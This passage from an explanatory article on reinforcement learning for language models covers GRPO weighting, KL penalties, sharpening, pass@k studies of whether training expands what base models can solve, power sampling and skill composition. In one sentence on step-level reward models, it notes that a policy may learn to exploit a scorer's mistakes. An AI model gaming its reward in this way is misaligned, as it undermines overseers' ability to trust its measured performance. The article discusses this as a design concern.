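| GRPO, with large groups | $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ | 2 | 10 |
| Imitating only the model's own correct answers | $\log p$ | 2 | 100 |

The weighting can determine whether a model starts learning. In *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, Tajwar, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained an image classifier by reward, giving it 1 for naming the right category and 0 otherwise. There are 1,000 categories, so an untrained network is right about 0.1% of the time. With 1,024 guesses per image, REINFORCE made no meaningful progress because it gave too little weight to the correct guesses. The researchers then divided each update by the number of correct guesses instead of the total number of guesses, which approximates the weighting in the last row of the table. With the same number of guesses per image, the classifier learned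 almost as well as one that was told the right categories.

All three functions reach their maximum when the model puts all the probability on correct answers. Davis and Recht conclude that no version of the algorithm can make progress if neither the model nor the engineer can generate a correct answer to begin with. Their analysis covers only rewards based on whether an answer is right or wrong. It doesn't imply that the trained model must stay close to the base model, because an answer can be correct even if nobody has written it yet.

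### What a penalty for leaving the base model does

Many training runs also penalise the model for moving away from the base model. The policy $\pi$ then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}})$$

where the KL term measures how far the two distributions are apart and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one answer to another changes the reward and the penalty by equal amounts. This gives an exact solution, which Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, among others, use:

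$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Training on human preferences has a solution of the same form. With a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for others, the base model's success rate $p$ becomes

$$p^* = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

If $\beta$ is 0.1, the reward divided by $\beta$ is 10, and the odds of a correct answer increase by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000:

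| Success rate of the base model | Success rate after training |
|---|---|
| 30% | 99.99% |
| 1% | 99.6% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 69% |
| 1 in a million | 2.2% |
| 1 in a billion | 2 in 100,000 |

Even the last row is a big change in practice, since one success would now take about 45,000 attempts on average instead of a billion. The formula also leaves the relative probabilities of correct answers unchanged. If a textbook proof was 1,000 times as likely as an original one before training, and both pass the check, it is still 1,000 times as likely afterwards. In this idealised form, reinforcement learning only reweights what the base model can already produce, and it does not favour novelty.

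But the penalty is often weak. DeepSeek set $\beta$ to 0.001 and, every 400 steps, replaced the penalty's reference model with the latest version of the model being trained. The effects of these replacements compound, so the penalty sets no fixed limit on how far training can go. If each round multiplied the odds by 22,000, an answer that started at one in a billion would reach 33% after two rounds and 99.99% after three. DeepSeek also rescales its rewards, so the formula doesn't describe its run exactly.

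The formula describes the best possible policy and assumes training can find it. It assigns a new probability to the one-in-a-billion answer even if the model never samples it. It also treats each question separately, although a real model uses the same parameters for all of them.

Huang and colleagues study a special case called "sharpening", a word others now use more loosely for any training that makes existing answers more likely. In their analysis, the model gets no outside feedback, and the reward is its own confidence, $\log \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)$. The solution is then the base probability raised to the power $1 + 1/\beta$, which works like a lower temperature applied to whole answers. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the probability of 78 in the primes example rises from 50% to 99.6%, and the correct answer, 77, almost disappears. A reward from a program that checks for the correct answer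 would instead have raised 77 to 99.99%.

Sharpening can still help where a model's most likely answer tends to be right. For Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, correct solutions to a set of mathematics problems were noticeably more probable on average than wrong ones. The most likely complete answer is also hard to find by sampling one token at a time, so training can bring out something that was already in the model but hard to reach. Huang and colleagues say that such training can't create information that the model lacks. That conclusion depends on their assumption of no outside feedback, so it doesn't apply to training with a proof checker or unit tests, where the feedback comes from outside the model.

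### Answers the model never samples

The usual argument that reinforcement learning can't add abilities is that it can't reward an answer the model never samples. Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025) write in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* that, in practice, GRPO and similar algorithms make no progress if almost none of a model's initial answers earn a reward.

With enough samples, the model could produce almost any text. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that what matters in practice is coverage, meaning whether correct answers are probable enough to appear in a feasible number of samples.

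If a correct answer has a probability of one in a million and each group has 8 samples, it takes an average of 125,000 groups to get the first reward. At 10,000 tokens per answer, that is 10 billion tokens. One update makes the correct answer only slightly more likely, so the second success may take nearly as long.

DeepSeek's run shows how far this is from normal practice. It generated 512 answers at each of 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million, but went through its set of questions only 1.6 times. Each question got about 26 answers. If a question had a success rate of one in a million, the chance of getting at least one correct answer to it during the run was about 26 in a million. If every question had been that hard, the whole run would have produced about five correct answers.

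The argument therefore holds as a claim about how much compute is needed. But it concerns the policy doing the sampling, and that policy changes during training.

### Learning the steps on easier problems

Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the model gets each one right 20% of the time. If the steps are independent, it solves the problem with probability $0.2^{10}$, or about once in 10 million attempts, which is too rare for direct training to work. The model solves two-step problems of the same kind 4% of the time, so nearly half of all groups of 16 attempts contain a success, and training can begin with these problems.

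If practice on short problems raises the success rate of each step to 50%, the model will solve the ten-step problem about once in 1,000 attempts. At 80%, it will solve it 11% of the time, often enough to train on that problem directly. The model earns a reward on the ten-step problem only at the end of a correct solution, so the training that makes its first success likely comes from other problems.

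This is possible because the model uses the same parameters for every question. An update on one question can therefore raise the probability of correct answers to another that the model has never solved, an effect that the formula for separate questions leaves out. It works only if the model reuses the steps it has learned and can combine them into longer solutions. If training on two-step problems teaches it only to recognise two-step problems, its success rate on longer ones won't change. We need experiments to find out which of these happens.

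Each of the ten steps in this example starts with a probability of 20%. If one of them had a probability of one in a billion, the model would almost never solve even the shorter problems containing that step. Easier problems therefore help most when a hard solution is an unlikely combination of fairly likely steps, and much less when it needs a single idea that the model almost never produces.

Developers can also raise the initial success rate through *mid-training*, extra training between pretraining and reinforcement learning in which the model imitates data similar to the tasks ahead. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) argues that mid-training has become more important as developers move to harder tasks, because ordinary web text contains few examples of people working through long tasks on a computer. Mid-training still requires good data, which someone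 or something has to produce.

Tuyls and colleagues instead give a bonus to answers that differ from the rest of their group. They represent each answer by the average of the model's internal activity while it processes the text, and the bonus grows with the distance from the other answers. Even if all the answers are wrong, their total rewards now differ, so training can still update the model. In that case the update moves the model towards unusual answers, which aren't necessarily better. In their experiments, the model's answers stayed more varied than with GRPO alone, and the model needed about a third as many attempts to solve the same share of a set of competition problems. Huang and colleagues also prove, for their simplified case, that an algorithm that explores deliberately can succeed even when the base model's coverage is too poor for imitating its best samples to work.

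### One verdict for thousands of tokens

AlphaGo Zero's search gave it a target for every move, but a language model usually gets one score for its whole answer. In *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) write this as a reward of zero for every token except the last. According to Dwarkesh, the algorithm may have to work out which of more than 100,000 tokens led to the right answer.

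GRPO gives every token in a correct answer the same advantage, including tokens in a mistake that the model later corrected. Comparing answers within a group removes part of the noise, because whatever all the answers share cancels out. The method otherwise relies on useful steps appearing more often in correct answers than in wrong ones, and that difference only shows over many answers.

Eric Jang ran into the same problem in Go. For some weeks, a coding mistake made Jang's program learn to copy the winner's moves instead of the moves the search preferred. It reached a win rate of about 50% against KataGo and then stopped improving. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Jang explained this with an example in which two equally strong players play 100 games of 300 moves each, and one wins 51 to 49. If the extra win came from a single good move, that move is one of 30,000, and the results don't identify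 it. Training on the search's choices avoids the problem. Jang added that learning from results alone can still work with millions of games and a good estimate of what an average player would have achieved.

The philosopher Toby Ord estimated the difference in information per token between reinforcement learning and pretraining in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). A pass-or-fail verdict carries at most one bit of information, the amount in the result of a fair coin toss. That is at most 0.0001 bits per token for a 10,000-token answer, and about a millionth of a bit per token for a task that takes a million tokens. In pretraining, each token of text carries up to 16 bits at first and about 3 bits later, once the model can predict most of it.

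One bit is also the best case. The expected information from a verdict is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

which is 1 bit at a success rate of 50%, 0.08 at 1%, and about 0.00002 at one in a million. Dwarkesh Patel, the host of the Dwarkesh Podcast, uses this formula to explain why it helps to order problems by difficulty, and why self-play has been so productive. An opponent of equal strength keeps the success rate near 50%, where each game is most informative.

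The formula also shows why the easier problems help in the ten-step example. Singling out a solution that occurs once in 10 million attempts takes only about 23 bits, but an attempt at the full problem yields 0.0000025 bits on average. An attempt at a single step, which succeeds 20% of the time, yields 0.72 bits on average, nearly 300,000 times as much.

These figures are upper limits, and Ord warns against reading too much into them. A graded reward can carry more than one bit, and much of the information in pretraining is of little use, such as the exact wording of a hasty forum comment. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency*, which its author calls speculative, argues that pretraining mixes information relevant to a particular task with a great deal that isn't, whereas every reward in reinforcement learning is about the task. It also notes that reinforcement learning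 usually beats repeatedly imitating the model's own successful answers, even though imitation provides a signal at every token.

DeepSeek's results support the view that a small amount of well-targeted information can greatly improve a model. The 5.3 million verdicts on correctness in its training run contained at most 5.3 million bits, or less than a megabyte. Over the same run, the model's score on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. So little information could hardly have taught a model mathematics from nothing, but it could be enough to make a model that had read a lot of mathematics use it much more reliably. Because the information rate is low, Ord expects large gains on the tasks in training and smaller ones elsewhere.

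AlphaGo Zero got more information from each game. In the invented position with three legal moves, the search changed the policy from 60/30/10 to 30/10/60. Measured in the same way as the training loss, this corrects the policy by about 1.1 bits for a single move, slightly more than a language model can get from a whole pass-or-fail answer. But AlphaGo Zero had to run 1,600 simulations before each move to get this information.

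### Why tree search is hard to apply to text

DeepSeek tried Monte Carlo tree search early in the project and gave it up. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the history of several AI projects, lists the reasons. A text has far more possible continuations than a chess position, so DeepSeek limited how many the search could try from each point, which could leave the model stuck with mediocre options. The search also needed a value model to judge unfinished answers, and this proved hard to train. Without accurate value estimates, the search couldn't reliably find better answers for the policy to learn from.

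A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{50{,}000}$ possible texts of 10,000 tokens, compared with about $10^{360}$ games of Go. Most of those texts are nonsense that a policy would rule out, so the number exaggerates the difficulty, as it does in Go. Judging unfinished work may be the more serious obstacle, because a proof can look promising until its last line and still be worthless. AlphaGo Zero, by contrast, could learn first from late positions, where the winner is fairly obvious.

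Another problem, which Jang pointed out, is that a search over text will almost never sample the same long continuation twice. AlphaGo Zero's training target for each move comes from how often the search visits it, so if 100 different continuations each get one visit, the counts are all equal and provide no target.

Later work has overcome some of these difficulties. *DeepSearch* (2025) builds tree search into the training of a language model by treating each block of 256 tokens as one move. An answer of up to 16,384 tokens is then at most 64 moves long, shorter than most games of Go. Block size is a compromise, since longer blocks make the tree narrower and the search less likely to find a correct solution. Jang also thinks some form of lookahead may return, especially in mathematics, where it is often possible to back up and see which paths look good.

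Another way to reduce the credit problem is to reward individual steps. Pan and colleagues describe models that score each step of an answer, which gives a denser signal than a single verdict. But a learned scoring model can be wrong, and the policy may learn to exploit its mistakes. For this reason, DeepSeek avoided such models for its reasoning tasks and used fixed rules, which gave less feedback but were harder to exploit.

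Language models may also learn to do some searching within a single answer. During DeepSeek's run, the answers grew longer, and the model increasingly checked its work, backed up and tried other approaches. In one example, it stops mid-equation, writes "Wait, wait", and starts again. Nobody had given it examples of this for the run, although its pretraining text presumably contained people correcting themselves. Patel suggested to Jang that this does part of the job of a tree search, and Jang tentatively agreed. It improves the answer, but unlike AlphaGo Zero's search, it doesn't give the update a better target for each step, so if the second attempt succeeds, training also makes the abandoned first attempt more likely.

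## Could the base model already solve what the trained model solves?

In most tests on small open models, the base model could already solve the problems the trained model solves if it was given a few hundred attempts at each. Reinforcement learning makes these models much more reliable on a single attempt, but afterward they can usually solve no more problems than before, and often fewer. The evidence is weaker for the hardest problems and for large models.

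### The pass@k test

DeepSeek's model improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, but this doesn't show whether the base model could have solved the same problems with more attempts. Yue and colleagues tested this on other models in 2025, and their paper was a runner-up for the best-paper award at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference. In their presentation, they asked whether language models had reached their "AlphaGo Moment", citing Move 37 as the example of a strategy that a program discovered on its own.

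They chose pass@k over two more practical measures. One is a majority vote among the answers, and the other lets a scoring program pick the best. Both can miss a correct answer that the model did produce, whereas pass@k counts the problem as solved. To reduce noise, the researchers draw $n$ answers, count the $c$ correct ones, and calculate the chance that a random choice of $k$ answers includes at least one of them:

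$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

If 1 of 128 answers to a problem is correct, the problem adds less than 0.01 to the total for pass@1, 0.5 for pass@64 and 1 for pass@128. If every answer is correct, it adds 1 to all three. The score therefore rises steeply with $k$ for a model that solves many problems only rarely, and stays almost flat for a model that gets nearly every problem either always right or always wrong.

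For mathematics, Yue and colleagues compared base versions of Qwen2.5 (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion) with versions of the same models trained by GRPO to get correct answers. They sampled between 128 and 1,024 answers per problem at a temperature of 0.6. Both versions got the same prompt, without worked examples. If anything, this put the base models at a disadvantage, because they often format answers badly without examples.

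### Where the curves cross

The trained models did better on single attempts, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark as $k$ rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of undergraduate science and mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at $k = 128$. The pattern was the same for programming and for mathematics problems with images, although the starting models in those tests had already received some training after pretraining.

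The lists of solved problems show the same pattern. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 at least once. The trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a batch of programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained version solved 20, only one of which the starting model had not solved.

Lucky guesses could account for some of the base models' lead in mathematics. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would produce the right answer at least once in 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues read solutions by hand, concentrating on problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. On grade-school problems, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. For the AIME, they first removed 12 problems that looked easy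 to guess. The base model then had a valid solution for five of the six hardest problems that they could judge, and the trained model for four of six.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, reached a different conclusion after a larger check. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a trained version on five mathematics benchmarks, counting a correct answer only if another language model also approved the reasoning. The base model often reached correct answers through flawed reasoning. The trained model scored well even when each solution had to pass several separate checks. The judging model was small and must have made some mistakes, but Yue and colleagues read solutions to very few problems, so guessing probably inflates the base models' lead in mathematics. Guessing can't explain the programming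 results, because lucky passes are rare there.

The crossing has also appeared in newer models, though the evidence is sometimes weak. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that training raised Qwen3-14B's pass@1 by 2.1 points and lowered its pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. In a set of 30 problems, that drop would amount to one problem.

### Problems gained and lost

Yue and colleagues also followed one 7-billion-parameter model through a training run on 2,000 competition problems, and tested it on 821 others:

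| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, new problems | Pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Between steps 150 and 450, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell. On new problems, pass@1 improved mostly in the first 150 steps, and pass@256 fell mostly after that. At step 150, the trained model was only 0.8 points behind the base model at $k = 256$, or about seven problems. Models trained with three of the five other algorithms the researchers tried matched the base model or did very slightly better. Early training thus more than doubled the model's accuracy and reduced its coverage very little.

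When Yue and colleagues added a weak penalty for moving away from the base model, pass@1 stayed about the same and pass@128 was much lower, although such a penalty might be expected to protect coverage. Sampling 32 answers per question during training instead of 8 helped slightly.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards). Suppose a model gets one of its eight training answers to a problem right, and its true success rate is one in eight. The chance that it would fail 256 times in a row is then about $10^{-15}$, so further training on that problem can't noticeably improve pass@256. But the training can still push the model towards whichever solutions it happened to sample. If that narrows the approaches the model tries on other problems, it may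 stop solving some problems that it used to solve occasionally.

A falling average can also hide new successes. Chen and colleagues trained another 7-billion-parameter model for 20 passes through about 7,500 problems and tested it on 976 others. The base model had failed 265 of these in all 256 attempts and solved the other 711 at least once. By the end of training, the model solved 38 of the 265 but no longer solved 152 of the 711, so pass@256 fell by 11.7 percentage points.

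Some of these changes are luck, because a problem with a tiny, unchanged success rate may yield no correct answers in one set of 256 attempts and one correct answer in the next. Of the 38 gains, 21 depended on a single correct answer and only 3 on five or more. Of the 152 losses, 32 were problems that the base model had solved at least five times. If the success rate had not changed, five correct answers would all fall in the later test only 3% of the time, and all in the earlier test equally rarely. The losses are therefore much better established than the gains.

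Chen and colleagues then trained only on problems where all eight sampled answers were wrong. GRPO gets no training signal from these, but they gave every wrong answer a reward of −1 without subtracting the group average, so each update made the sampled mistakes less likely. This raised pass@256 above the base model's level on difficult benchmarks. A refined version, which also gives some weight to problems with up to three correct answers, solved 19 of the 30 problems on the 2025 AIME in 256 attempts, compared with 16 for the base model and 14 for GRPO. On three larger benchmarks, it scored within half a point of the base model. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning doesn't have to reduce coverage, but the evidence that it increased coverage is mainly a few AIME problems.

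Another remedy is to reward the model for pass@k directly. In *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues, 2026), the basic signal compares answers in pairs and credits a correct answer only if the other is wrong, so the model gains little from repeating a solution it already finds reliably. Averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, a less noisy version of this method improved pass@256 over an earlier one by 5.2% for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and by 2.4% for a smaller Llama model. It also beat GRPO at larger values of $k$, though GRPO remained competitive at very small ones. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends sharpening on easy problems and doing more to protect variety on those the model can only just solve.

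### Would the base model write the same solutions?

Coverage concerns which problems a model solves. Yue and colleagues also tested whether the base model might have written the trained model's solutions. They used *perplexity*, which is low when a model assigns a text high probability. It equals $e^L$, where $L$ is the model's average cross-entropy loss per token of the answer. A model that gives every token a probability of 80% has a perplexity of 1.25.

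The researchers took two AIME problems and had both models generate 16 answers to each. The base model's perplexity on the trained model's answers was about as low as on the more predictable of its own answers. They concluded that the trained model's reasoning was already in the base model's distribution.

Two problems are a very small sample, and perplexity is an average, so it is poor at detecting a rare but decisive step. If one token in a 1,000-token solution with a perplexity of 1.25 had a probability of one in a million instead of 80%, the perplexity would rise only to about 1.27, but the base model would be 800,000 times less likely to write the solution. The test shows little more than that the trained model's answers are mostly ordinary text for the base model.

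Yue and colleagues got a different result with *distillation*, in which one model trains on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. They tested a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's worked solutions, and it solved more problems than its base model at every value of $k$. This shows that pass@k can detect an expansion in a model of this size. But DeepSeek-R1 had itself trained partly by reinforcement learning, and the experiment can't separate the effect of that training on its ability from the effect of its much larger size.

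### Getting the gain without training

If reinforcement learning only makes a base model's more likely answers even more likely, a better way of sampling from the base model should achieve the same thing. Karan and Du (2025) tried this in *Reasoning with Sampling* using *power sampling*, which raises the probability of each complete answer to a power, in their case the fourth, and rescales the results to sum to one.

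Low temperature does something similar one token at a time, but the results can be very different. Suppose a solution can begin in two ways. The first leads to a single continuation, which is correct, and the model writes it 40% of the time. The second leads to three wrong answers with probabilities of 20% each. At a temperature of 0.25, the program compares $0.4^4$ with $0.6^4$ and picks the correct beginning only 16% of the time. Power sampling compares $0.4^4$ with $3 \times 0.2^4$ and picks it 84% of the time, because its choice depends on the probability of each full solution that follows from a beginning.

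No program can list every possible answer and raise its probability to a power, so Karan and Du approximate the result. The model writes 192 tokens, then goes back to a random point and rewrites everything after it. The program keeps either the new version or the old one, with a preference for the version the base model considers more probable. It repeats this ten times before adding another 192 tokens. The procedure needs no training and never checks an answer, but it generates about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. The table gives the scores for Qwen2.5-Math-7B:

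| Method | Mathematics (MATH500) | Programming (HumanEval) | Science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| Reinforcement learning on mathematics | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

Power sampling recovered 87% of the gain from reinforcement learning in mathematics, and low temperature alone recovered 67%. In programming, which wasn't part of the reinforcement learning, power sampling did better than the trained model. Power sampling also kept the base model's coverage at large $k$ on the mathematics problems. These results strongly support the sharpening account for problems of this difficulty.

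*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026) identifies 29 grade-school problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. But the researchers had chosen problems that the base model got wrong when it always picked its most likely next token. With ordinary sampling, it already solved them 23.5% of the time on average. The result shows that training made the model more reliable on easy problems, but it can't show what happens on problems where the base model almost always fails.

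Their study of a similar model also found that much of the early gain came from presentation. Training mainly strengthened internal features linked to arithmetic symbols, step breaks and the markers around a final answer. When the researchers strengthened those features in the base model by hand, the share of answers that were both correct and in the required format rose from 5.0% to 19.2%, slightly above the trained model's 17.5%. The share of correct answers in any format changed much less. But it rose from 30.0% to 40.8% after 2,000 more training steps, so longer training improved the mathematics.

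### Harder problems and a few different tokens

Power sampling does much worse on harder problems. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested it on AIME problems with Qwen3-4B-Base. On the 2024 problems it scored 9.6%, compared with 10.0% for ordinary sampling and 23.1% for the trained model. On the 2025 problems it scored 13.8%, about the same as always choosing the most likely token, while the trained model scored 22.9%.

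Even on MATH500, power sampling recovered only 18% of the gain for this model. Part of the disagreement with Karan and Du arises because Zhang and colleagues measured the gain from a baseline at temperature 0.6, which already includes some of the benefit of sharpening. Power sampling also worked poorly on long answers. The share of AIME responses without a final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%, and more responses got stuck in repetition. A better approximation might therefore recover more of the gain, but no one has yet used power sampling to match reinforcement learning on these problems.

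Zhang and colleagues then tested how many of the trained model's token choices the base model would need to reach similar accuracy. At every step, their program compares the most likely next token under each model. If the two match, the base model samples the next token as usual. If they differ, the program inserts the trained model's choice, which happened for about 4% of tokens. Over all 120 problems from the 2022 to 2025 AIME, these insertions raised the base model's accuracy from 10.0% to 18.4%, compared with 19.3% for the trained model, recovering 90.5% of the gain.

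The first borrowed word was always "Alright", which is how the trained model usually begins. Forcing the base model to start with it, with no other help, recovered 35% of the gain. The later tokens contributed more and were harder to imitate. In a sample of successful answers, three quarters of the changes were ordinary changes of wording. The trained model also often wrote "Wait" before checking a result, but a simple rule that made the base model write "Wait" at certain kinds of places cut its accuracy to 4.5%. The trained model seems to have learned when to stop and check, which a fixed rule can't reproduce.

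In a separate run with several hundred answers per problem, the combination also solved more problems than either model:

| | Pass@1 | Pass@16 | Pass@64 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.3% | 31.0% | 43.3% | 61.6% |
| Trained model | 19.8% | 39.4% | 51.9% | 61.4% |
| Base model with borrowed tokens | 19.0% | 41.7% | 54.7% | 67.5% |

The trained model's lead had disappeared by 256 attempts, as in the earlier studies, but its choices still helped the base model solve about 6% more of the problems. A mixture that took most of its complete answers from the trained model and the rest from the base model reached only 61.5%, so the benefit came from combining the two models within an answer. This combination's lead over the trained model is statistically significant, but its lead over the base model narrowly misses significance.

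Zhang and colleagues point out that none of this proves that reinforcement learning created solutions the base model could never reach. A token that isn't the base model's first choice may still be its second. But small differences multiply over a long answer, as in the ten-step problem, so the base model may rarely find the whole solution even if it can do every step. Some of what the trained model learned may help only when the answers stay varied, so its low coverage doesn't mean that it learned nothing useful.

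### How much a crossing can prove

When the base model's curve rises above the trained model's at some $k$, the base model solves more of the test problems in $k$ attempts, so training hasn't increased the total number solved with that many attempts. Training can still produce gains on particular problems, as the 38 new successes in Chen and colleagues' experiment show, and the comparison doesn't show what either model would do with a million attempts.

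Pass@k is also a strange standard to apply to discovery. AlphaGo's imitation network would probably have produced Move 37 within 10,000 samples, so by this standard the imitator could already find the move that Yue and colleagues cite as a discovery. Pass@k also assumes that something can pick out the correct answer. A checker does this in these tests, but a user with 256 different answers to a new question may be unable to.

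A better test would use problems that the base model fails even after many attempts. *MATH-Beyond* collects high-school-level problems that common open models with up to 8 billion parameters fail in this way. Two 1.5-billion-parameter models trained with reinforcement learning also did poorly on them, even with 1,024 attempts. This is stronger evidence against expansion than a crossing, at least for small models and the training methods used so far.

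The result also depends on what a model learned before reinforcement learning. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning applied directly to a pretraining checkpoint raised both pass@1 and pass@32. When the model had first imitated correct solutions to the same questions, imitation raised pass@32, and reinforcement learning then improved pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32. The researchers suspect that, after imitation, the model had little left to discover through reinforcement learning. However, 32 attempts are too few to show much about the limits of the base model.

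Most of these experiments are very small compared with the training of leading models. The run in the table of training steps used a model with 7 billion parameters and generated about 460,000 answers, less than a tenth of the 5.3 million in DeepSeek's run. Leading developers generally don't release their base models, so outsiders can't repeat the comparison on the strongest systems.

The few results from larger models disagree. Yue and colleagues report a preliminary test of Magistral Medium, a much stronger model that Mistral trained by reinforcement learning alone. Training produced a gain of nearly 50% in pass@1 on the 2024 AIME, but they found no expansion in the range of problems this model could solve either. *Ring-Zero* (2026) tracked a trillion-parameter model and found that pass@1024 rose early in training and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept climbing. Some of the early rise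 may reflect better formatting, but in this run at least, reinforcement learning first increased the number of problems the model could solve and then only made it more reliable.

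## When does reinforcement learning add an ability the base model lacked?

Reinforcement learning can add an ability when the model can already perform the individual steps and occasionally combines them. The clearest evidence comes from experiments in which researchers chose all of the model's training data. Outsiders don't know which problems were in an ordinary open model's pretraining text, so if the model solves a seemingly new problem after reinforcement learning, that text may have included the solution.

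### Training at the edge of competence

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, pretrained small models with 100 million parameters only on arithmetic word problems generated by a program. The program sets which quantities depend on which others, then writes a story around them. An invented example is "The zoo has 6 owls and a third as many elephants. How many animals does it have?", which takes two operations. Problems with more operations are harder, and the same problem can be rewritten to be about teachers at a school.

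Pretraining covered 10 billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 operations. The researchers then trained copies of the model with GRPO, each on 200,000 problems from one of four ranges: 7 to 10 operations, 9 to 12, 11 to 14, or 17 to 20. In the tests, an answer counted as correct only if every intermediate step was right, which excludes lucky guesses.

| Operations in the test problems | Base model, 128 attempts | Effect of reinforcement learning |
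|---|---|---|
| 2 to 10 | Solves nearly all | Higher pass@1, no gain in pass@128 |
| 11 to 14 | Solves some | Higher pass@128 after training on 11 to 14 |
| 15 to 20 | Solves almost none | Higher pass@128 after training on 11 to 14 |

Training raised pass@128 by up to 42 percentage points when it used problems at what Zhang and colleagues call the model's "edge of competence", meaning problems that the model usually fails but sometimes solves. Problems that were too easy or much too hard didn't have this effect. The researchers recommend choosing problems that the model fails on one attempt but solves within many, and choosing again as it improves, because it will then sometimes solve problems that used to be out of reach.

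Zhang and colleagues think this explains why researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning expands what a model can solve. Web text covers school mathematics and programming heavily, so the studies in which base models caught up at large $k$ would be like the first row of the table. This is probably part of the explanation. But the small model already solved nearly everything in that row, so its pass@128 had almost no room to rise. In Yue and colleagues' AIME test, the base model left several problems unsolved, and the trained version didn't solve those either, so room for improvement was not enough. Perhaps too few of the training problems were at the edge of that model's ability.

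A second experiment tested how much a model must already know about a subject for reinforcement learning to extend its ability there. The pretraining data included problems with up to 20 operations in one setting, such as zoos, but only two-operation problems in another, such as schools. Reinforcement learning then used both settings equally, at every length. When school problems made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, the model didn't learn to solve the long ones. With 1%, it learned to solve even those with 20 operations, and pass@128 rose by up to 60 points. Its correct solutions to the longer problems often differed in structure from those it had seen in the first setting.

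The 1% figure shouldn't be applied to ordinary language models. One per cent of 10 billion tokens is 100 million tokens, and most specialist subjects make up far less than 1% of the web. A large model may need a certain amount of text on a subject rather than a certain share, and this experiment can't distinguish the two. The result does show that the model needed to see only the simplest school problems in pretraining, because it could reuse the long chains of reasoning it had learned in the other setting.

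Mid-training can supply what the base model lacks. Zhang and colleagues divided a fixed amount of computation between mid-training, in which the model imitated solutions to problems with 11 to 14 operations, and reinforcement learning on the same range. On problems with 15 to 20 operations, a combination of the two beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8 points. Giving most of the computation to reinforcement learning worked best on these hardest problems, while giving it a smaller share produced the best pass@1 on problems with 11 to 14 operations.

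### Combining skills

Longer word problems need more steps of a familiar kind. *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen et al., 2025) tested whether a model can learn to combine two skills it has only used separately. Each skill was predicting what a function does to a string of characters. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) gives a simple example with two functions. F moves the first digit to the end, so 12345 becomes 23451. G adds 3 to the first digit, so 12345 becomes 42345. Applying F and then G gives 53451, while G and then F gives 23454. To get this right, a model has to work out the intermediate string and apply the second function to it.

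Yuan and colleagues taught a language model individual functions, such as $f$ and $g$, but withheld every combination, such as $f(g(x))$. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on problems that required combining functions. The model learned to solve combinations it hadn't seen, including chains of more than two functions, longer than any in its training. It could also combine skills in a different task if it already knew that task's basic operations. Next-token training on the same data produced none of these results.

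What the model learned depended on what it practised. In a blog version of the work, Yuan and colleagues report that reinforcement learning on single functions improved those functions but didn't teach the model to combine them. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) similarly found that practice on separate skills didn't prepare a model well for chains of them, although practice on chains also improved the separate skills. *OMEGA* (2025) had reported a similar failure in mathematics. After training, models often scored above 69% on each of two skills, but in almost all cases they couldn't solve problems that needed both. Their accuracy on problems that called for a new strategy stayed near zero in most settings.

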